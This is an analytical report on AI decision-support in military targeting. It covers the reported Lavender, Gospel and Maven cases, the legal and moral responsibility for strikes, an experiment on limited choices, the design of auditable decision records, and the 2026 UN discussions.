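The best-known figure for how long a human review takes comes from Israel's war in Gaza, and it too rests on unnamed sources. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. They described Lavender, software that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. They said that early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people, and that officers had permission to adopt its lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

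That check had some logic, since the armed groups have few women and a woman on the list was almost certainly a mistake. But it could catch only that kind of mistake. A man whose phone had once belonged to a fighter would pass, as would one with a fighter's name. The officers said the army had approved this use after a sample of several hundred names showed Lavender to be right about 90% of the time. If the same rate held for all 37,000, the list would include about 3,700 people who did not belong on it. (The army did not attack everyone on the list, so this is not an estimate of wrongful strikes.)

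The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions. In that statement, the military did not say how long an examination takes. Both accounts could be accurate, because the military described its rules and the officers described what they did. If the officers are right, the formal boundary was the officer's approval, but the rating had in effect settled the decision about 20 seconds earlier. At 20 seconds per name, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

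The officers also said that the number of people on the list depended on where the army set the threshold for counting someone as an operative, a choice made before anyone reviewed a name. It is the same kind of choice as the score of seven in the story about Christo, but it could add thousands of names at a time. Officers reportedly did not have to open the underlying intelligence to see whether the phone and the name belonged to the same man. That check was the most likely to have changed an outcome, and nobody could have done it in 20 seconds.

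Gospel, a separate system, recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said in 2023 that the army had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the software had produced 100 a day during the fighting of 2021. In November 2023, the army said that Gospel gives recommendations to a human analyst, and that the aim is a "complete match" between the machine's recommendation and the analyst's identification.

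Complete agreement between Gospel's recommendation and the analyst's identification is an awkward aim for a system of review. Like a low rate of refusal, it could mean that the recommendations are good or that analysts defer to them. Agreement would be more informative if the analyst identified the building before seeing the recommendation. Gospel's formal decision boundary lies somewhere after the analyst's identification, but public evidence does not show at what point any particular strike was settled.

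Nadibaidze and colleagues, who review all of these reports and a third Israeli system, Where's Daddy, present such cases as "indicative of trends rather than as a definitive description". They note that it is hard to identify what part software played in a particular strike without privileged access. The same caution applies to Minab, although outsiders can check that story against satellite images, whereas for Lavender they have only the accounts of the officers and the army.

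### Barisha and Somalia

Maven may have contributed to civilian deaths years before the war with Iran. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, describes an October 2019 strike near the Syrian village of Barisha. The Intercept published the same investigation as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, so the two versions count as one piece of evidence.

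American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a man called Barakat home from work at an olive press. Most of the American surveillance was pointing at the compound, and the people watching had missed the vehicle, but Maven's computer vision detected it. The ground commander called in an attack, and helicopters killed both friends. Barakat lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians and never released the results of a second review.

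Maven's part in this became public only in 2026, through Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. If her account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle. The detection would count as a success in a test of the vision model, even though two farm workers died because of it. Deciding whether the vehicle was a threat was a separate judgement that belonged to the commander, who had troops on the ground and perhaps very little time.

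The formal boundary was therefore the commander's call, and there is a good case that the effective boundary was too. By revealing the vehicle, the detection made the attack possible but not inevitable. The useful check would have been a second look at what the vehicle was doing, such as whether it was heading towards the raid or away from it. But the software was most valuable where people were not watching, so there may have been no spare camera to confirm what it had found.

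The other half of the investigation concerns Somalia. Maven arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle airbase, where American special forces were stationed. Engineers had already trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Colin Carroll, who led its integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars such as those in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan. Shabibi's main finding is that civilian harm increased after Maven was introduced, and he concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced it.

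Advocates of military AI often promise greater precision. If deaths rose after the software arrived, the record does not support that promise. But a rise in deaths would not show that the software caused it, because other things changed too. In March 2017, nine months before Maven reached Baledogle, President Trump loosened the rules for American strikes in Somalia. The number of strikes grew from about 35 in 2017 to about 60 in 2019.

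Suppose each strike killed 0.2 civilians on average, with or without Maven. Then 35 strikes would kill 7 people and 60 would kill 12, a 71% increase due entirely to the larger number of strikes. Deaths per strike would be a better measure, but looser rules can raise it too, since they allow commanders to accept more risk to civilians. Monitors may also have become better at finding deaths. And if the Pentagon chose Somalia for early trials partly because oversight there was weak, as Carroll's remark might suggest, the weak oversight could explain some of the later harm.

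Comparing Somalia with a similar campaign that did not have Maven would help isolate Maven's effect. If deaths per strike rose from 0.20 to 0.30 in Somalia and from 0.20 to 0.28 in the other campaign over the same years, about 0.02 of the rise could be attributed to Maven. That estimate still assumes that the two campaigns would otherwise have changed in the same way.

The best evidence would be a list of strikes showing which ones used Maven's detections, who confirmed those detections and what investigators later found on the ground. The number of strikes that Maven assisted remains classified, even for Iraq and Syria. Without such a list, nobody outside the military can say whether a person or a model found the target of any given strike in Somalia, let alone at what stage the decision to attack was settled or which check might have stopped it.

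## Who answers for a decision, and what records can prove

A list showing which strikes used Maven's detections would also help establish who should answer for the deaths. Suppose an officer approves the timber lorry as a missile launcher, and the strike kills its driver. The driver's family could ask whether the state owes them compensation, whether anyone committed a crime, whether the commander should lose their job, and whether anyone did wrong. The same facts can lead to a different answer to each question.

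### Four forms of responsibility

State responsibility is usually the easiest to establish. Under the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, which the United States has ratified, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do and may have to pay compensation. The family doesn't have to find out which analyst made the mistake or prove that anyone meant harm, but they must show that the strike broke the law, and lawyers disagree about whether an honest mistake does. Just Security treats the duty to attack only military objectives as an objective standard, but notes that the United States considers it met if the attacker reasonably and in good faith believed the target was lawful. Few courts can hear such a claim against a foreign army, so any payment is likely to be voluntary.

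Individual criminal liability requires much more. The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to attack civilian objects "intentionally", and an officer who believed the lorry was a launcher had no such intention. A war crimes prosecution over the Minab school is unlikely for the same reason, according to Just Security. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set a lower standard in its 2003 Galić judgment, which accepted recklessness but not negligence. Under that standard, an officer who ignored a specific warning might be liable.

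The United States has not joined the Rome Statute, and Just Security considers US military law a more realistic route to accountability. To prove dereliction of duty, prosecutors must show that the accused had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and failed to perform it, even if only through negligence. But the offence applies only to uniformed service members, so neither a civilian analyst who left the wrong label in a database nor a supplier's engineer could commit it.

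Command responsibility has two meanings that people often confuse. The criminal-law meaning makes commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes if they failed to prevent or punish them. Just Security describes the test as knowing of the violation or consciously disregarding clear information about it. The Rome Statute applies that test to civilian superiors, but military commanders can also be liable if they "should have known" of the crimes. Either way, a subordinate must have committed a crime. A vision model cannot commit one, so if everyone below the commander made an honest mistake, there is no crime for the commander to answer for.

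In the everyday military sense, command responsibility means that commanders answer for whatever their unit does, including its mistakes, and can lose their post over it. Assaad and Dorsey (2025) seem to mean this broader duty when they write in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that command responsibility "persists regardless of the platform used".

Moral responsibility does not depend on a court's ruling. On the usual philosophical account, a person is morally responsible for a harm only if they contributed to it and understood the situation well enough to see what they were doing. Several people can meet both conditions to different degrees. The engineer who set the cut-off at 0.80 might bear some of the blame for the driver's death even if they broke no law.

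### Precautions when the commander relies on software

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I applies to everyone who plans or decides upon an attack. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose means and methods that limit harm to civilians, and refrain from an attack that would cause excessive harm. They must also call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military, so a pilot who sees logs on the trailer must hold fire even if the commander approved the strike. The United States is not a party to the Protocol, but Just Security treats the article as binding customary law.

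The duty covers planning, so it begins well before the formal decision boundary. Neither the analyst who builds a target folder nor the commander can leave verification to the other.

The article does not forbid reliance on software. Commanders have always relied on scouts and informants who could be wrong. Blanchard and Bruun treat the permitted degree of reliance as an open question. One way to approach it is to ask what else the commander could have done, and with what consequences. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) cites a treaty that defines feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible", taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account.

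Suppose a drone could film the long vehicle again in 12 minutes. If launchers stay in place for two hours on average, waiting carries about a 10% risk of losing a real launcher. A calibrated score of 0.83 means there is a 17% chance that the vehicle is something else. It would be hard to argue that a second look was infeasible. That would be much easier to argue if the vehicle seemed to be raising a missile, because people could die during the 12-minute wait.

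The law also presumes, in case of doubt, that an object normally used for civilian purposes, such as a school, is civilian. No treaty defines "doubt" as a probability, so a score alone cannot settle whether an object is civilian.

Human Rights Watch argues that an army cannot use a lack of time for checking as an excuse if it chose an AI system that shortens that time. This is persuasive for fixed sites, since a headquarters that takes on 5,000 targets a day with 20 reviewers has created its own shortage of time. It is less persuasive for a launcher that is about to fire, because the enemy sets the deadline. Speed also has military value, which the treaty definition allows commanders to consider, so courts may not accept the argument in every case.

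Human Rights Watch also objects that users of an opaque system must make legal judgements from an account of events they cannot check. Taken literally, this objection would rule out many human sources too. But an army can measure a model's error rate before using it, and can rarely do the same for an informant. A commander who never asks for the error rate has arguably failed to take a feasible precaution.

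Article 36 of the Protocol requires legal reviews of new weapons and methods, but Assaad and Dorsey doubt that these reviews are enough to supply such information. They think Israel's Lavender and Gospel could in principle have passed, because the problem was mainly how the army used them. Use can also change after a review, so an approval of Maven for video analysis might not cover targeting.

### How moving the boundary moves the blame

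In the lorry case, each possible handover point separates knowledge, power and blame differently. The last column is a judgement about what would probably happen.

| Where the handover lies | What the person deciding knows | Who can still refuse | Who probably takes the blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside an armed drone's model | The drone's settings and search area, but nothing about this lorry | Nobody, unless someone is watching | The officer who launched the drone, or nobody |
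| Target nomination | The image and its surroundings, but not when or how a strike would happen | The analyst, and later reviewers | A junior analyst |
| Target validation | The contents of the file | The board, and later the commander and pilot | The board as a group, so perhaps none of its members |
| Strike order | A summary, the weapon and the expected civilian harm | The commander, and later the pilot | The commander |
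| Weapon release | What the lorry looks like now, but little about why it became a target | The pilot, for a few seconds | The pilot |

The armed drone is closest to the case behind the responsibility-gap argument, which the philosopher Andreas Matthias set out in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). People normally hold a machine's operator responsible for it because the operator can control it and predict its behaviour. If the machine learns its own behaviour, its maker and operator may both be unable to predict it. Blaming them would then be unfair, so society has to either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

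Robert Sparrow applied this to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He starts from the premise that fighting justly requires someone who can fairly be held responsible for the deaths. The programmers of an autonomous weapon cannot foresee each of its choices and may have warned that it could make mistakes. The commander sent it into the area but did not choose the target. Punishing the machine would be meaningless. Sparrow therefore concludes that using such a weapon would be unethical.

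Defenders of existing law reply that commanders and states remain answerable. A commander who launches a drone knowing that 17 of every 100 vehicles it attacks will not be the intended targets has accepted that risk, even without knowing which ones. A commander who launches it when nobody has measured the error rate has also made a choice. The state is responsible whatever anyone knew or intended.

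This reply is strong, but it leaves a gap in criminal liability, where intention usually matters. AI did not create that gap. At Minab, people supplied the wrong label, and a war crimes conviction still looks unlikely. But AI can widen the gap by dividing the relevant knowledge among more people, until each of them has a reasonable excuse.

Decision support also creates the opposite danger, that blame lands on someone who had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". The operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisation behind it, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for which many people blamed the operators. A light in the control room had seemed to show that a valve was closed,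 but it showed only that the signal to close it had been sent.

If the strike had gone wrong, the Australian commander who had 90 seconds to judge a coalition partner's recommendation would have been in much the same position. It would have been true that a human made the final decision, but saying so would have drawn attention away from whoever allowed only 90 seconds.

### An experiment with greyed-out options

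In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how the number of available options affects an overseer's sense of responsibility. They recruited 280 people online and kept 274 after cleaning the data. Participants watched ten 40-second videos of an autonomous civilian delivery drone that ran into trouble, such as bad weather. Six possible actions then appeared, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the group.

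A safe action was always available in the first nine rounds. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one failure. Participants then rated their own responsibility, the system's and the developer's on seven-point scales.

People with a single option felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, with no significant difference among the other three groups. They also felt that they had known less and had less influence on the crash. They chose more quickly and more accurately, but cutting the options from six to two did not significantly improve accuracy. According to the abstract, ratings of the AI's responsibility did not change between groups, but the detailed results include a significant difference between the one-option and six-option groups. They include no significant difference in ratings of the developer's responsibility.

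Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options as long as a meaningful choice remains, but they warn against "pseudo-choices", which give people something to click but no real influence. The last round of their own experiment seems to have offered a pseudo-choice, because nothing could have prevented the crash, yet participants with two or more options still felt more responsible than those with one. Participants may have been thinking of the nine earlier rounds, in which their choices had counted. Or people may feel responsible whenever they seem to have a choice, whether or not it is real.

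That second possibility is worrying for targeting. An officer who picks one of three weapons to use against the lorry may feel fully responsible, even though the screen never offered the option of waiting for another image. The experiment cannot show that military officers would react this way, because it measured the feelings of people with no particular expertise in a simulation without real consequences.

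### Integrators

Someone decides which options a military AI system shows its users. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) divides the people around such a system into developers, who create it, users, who act on its output, and integrators, who fit it into the existing organisation. Integrators can be project managers, engineers, interface designers or lawyers. They tell developers how the military will use the system and make sure that users can interpret and question its output. The paper is about decisions to go to war, but targeting systems need the same work.

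They argue that new technology often fails when people use it, even if the technology is sound. In the Second World War, Japanese forces reused codewords, which helped American codebreakers uncover the plan to attack Midway. Better training might have prevented this. The Minab case apparently included a more basic failure of integration, because the analyst's note about the school was in a tool that was not linked to the target database.

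Integrators are easy to overlook when responsibility is assigned. The person who connects a vision model to the target list may choose the cut-off, the fields on the screen and where warnings appear, and these choices affect thousands of targets. Article 57 probably does not apply to integrators directly, because they do not plan any particular attack. An integrator who is a civilian contractor also could not commit the military offence of dereliction, though the state is still responsible for the result.

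Naming a new group also gives the other participants someone else to blame. A practical remedy would be to have a named official sign for each setting that can remove a target from view or add one to a list. Investigators could then ask that official why the cut-off was 0.80.

### A useful decision record

Assaad and Dorsey want auditability at every stage: target development, validation, engagement and assessment after the strike. They also think accountability requires mapping the points in the targeting cycle at which people decide. For the lorry, a useful record at each of those points might look like this:

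| Entry | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Third release; cut-off of 0.80, with the name of the official who approved it | Whether anyone had tested this version for this use |
| Data and their age | Satellite image, 40 minutes old; site label last confirmed eight years ago | Whether the reviewer relied on outdated information |
| Checks triggered | Warning about the old label | What the system told the reviewer |
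| Options shown | Three weapons; no option to wait | What the reviewer could easily choose |
| Overrides and reasons | Reviewer dismissed the warning: "new image confirms use" | Who accepted the risk, and on what grounds |
| Time spent | File open for 140 seconds, original image for 9 | Whether a proper check was even possible |
| Approver | Name, office and limits of delegated authority | Who had the power to refuse |

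Records would be more useful if they included the reviewer's own identification, entered before the software's label appears. If the reviewer first entered "lorry" and changed it to "launcher" after seeing the software's score, investigators would know that the software had probably changed the outcome.

Software can capture most of these entries automatically. People have to give the reasons, but this takes little time. A 30-second explanation for each of 2,000 daily reviews would take 1,000 minutes in total. In the earlier example, where 20 reviewers are on duty around the clock, that is about 4% of the 23,040 minutes they have for review each day.

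The record also has to resist later changes. A common method attaches to each entry a short code computed from that entry and the previous code. If someone alters an old entry, the codes from that point on no longer match. Whoever controls the whole log could still recompute all the codes, so an independent office should regularly receive a copy of the latest one. The office could then check that nobody had since rewritten the entries up to that point, though not that those entries were true in the first place.

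### What a log cannot prove

Two officers may leave identical logs even if only one of them checks what the image shows. Suppose both keep the lorry's file open for four minutes, look at the original image and click "approve", but one compares the trailer with pictures of known launchers while the other talks to a colleague about the next shift.

Logs are much better evidence that a review didn't happen than that it did. An officer who approved a file after four seconds did not read the three-page report in it, but one who took four minutes may or may not have. Reviewers who know they are being timed may keep files open longer without reading any more. Written reasons help a little, unless reviewers paste the same sentence into every file. Planted lorries are a better test of attention, but they measure a team's performance and cannot show what an officer was thinking about one target.

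A log also rarely proves what caused a decision. The officer might have approved the lorry as a target without seeing a score, because a missile had come from that valley an hour earlier. A language model's written explanation doesn't settle the matter either, because it may not match how the model reached its output. A log of reviews also omits the launcher under the netting unless the system kept the detections it rejected.

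Even so, good records could resolve some important disputes. In the Minab case, they could show whether the warning about old data appeared, on whose screen, and who dismissed it. That would make it much easier to tell whether the commander was careless or the system was badly connected.

Outsiders would learn this only if they were allowed to see the records. A log that stays inside a command can support discipline, retraining or a court-martial, but the public has to trust the institution under investigation to report what it found. The Pentagon's delay in publishing its Minab inquiry shows how little evidence may help bereaved families while it remains unpublished. Suppliers may also hold some of the logs. Secrecy can also harm the officer who takes the blame, if the record that would clear them is classified.

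States have a duty to investigate credible allegations of serious violations. Just Security argues that the law also requires them to disclose the investigation publicly. The rules it cites clearly support the duty to investigate and, where appropriate, to prosecute, but as Just Security describes them, none expressly requires public disclosure.

Armed forces have good reasons to hide some details, such as the position of a sensor or the name of an informant, but not to hide everything. A military could give full records to an independent body with security clearance and publish summary figures after a delay, including how many targets software had first flagged, how many of those targets reviewers rejected, and the median time per review. An enemy might learn something about a headquarters' capacity from the median, but a year-old figure would be of limited use.

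### The June 2026 exchanges at the UN

States discussed these problems in Geneva from 15 to 17 June, at what Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, describes as the first such meeting under UN auspices. The UN General Assembly had approved the underlying resolution by 167 votes to 5. The United States and Russia had opposed it at the committee stage, as Klare (2025) reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The mandate was limited to an exchange of views and a factual summary by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

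The United States, which had just used Maven on a large scale, was absent from the discussion of such systems. Russia's representative firmly opposed any binding measures. India's ambassador, Charanjeet Singh, told the meeting that responsibility for decisions on the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines", according to the broadcaster NDTV. Few governments would disagree, but the statement does not specify which person is answerable or what records they must keep.

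Human Rights Watch asked for an immediate moratorium on basing targeting decisions on any AI system until states had guaranteed, among other things, meaningful human control and traceability. It also wanted states to disclose immediately what role AI plays in their use of force. The moratorium would prevent people from carelessly approving AI-generated targets, but it would also remove any benefit to civilians from better detection. Disclosure seems more achievable, and without it outsiders cannot tell whether that benefit exists. Privacy International's *Statement for Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argued that human rights law already binds states throughout a system's life, in war as well as peace.

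The measures under discussion ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to sharing information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. A policy brief by Arguello, in *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction*, develops remarks she made at the exchanges into more practical guidance for states that buy their systems abroad, covering auditability, the communication of incidents and questions to ask before signing a contract. Before signing, a buyer can insist on access to logs without waiting for a treaty.

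After thirteen sessions, participants agreed that they should keep talking but not on what to do. *Human Rights in the Shadow of Military Exceptionalism* (Opinio Juris, 2026), written by participants, notes that the official discussions treated military AI as largely separate from the wider debate on governing AI. That separation is hard to defend when armed forces buy versions of commercial models.

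On 30 October, the General Assembly's First Committee adopted a further resolution with the support of 171 states (Nguyen, 2026, *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*). It provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use. The separate UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in November with an agreement to hold more talks but no firm commitment to restrict the weapons (AP, 2026, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*).

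The closest thing to an agreed rule on records came from outside the UN, at the 2026 conference on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain. Its recommendations, which covered automated weapon systems, included documenting decisions so that accountability can still be traced. Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported that 35 of the 80 states represented signed them.
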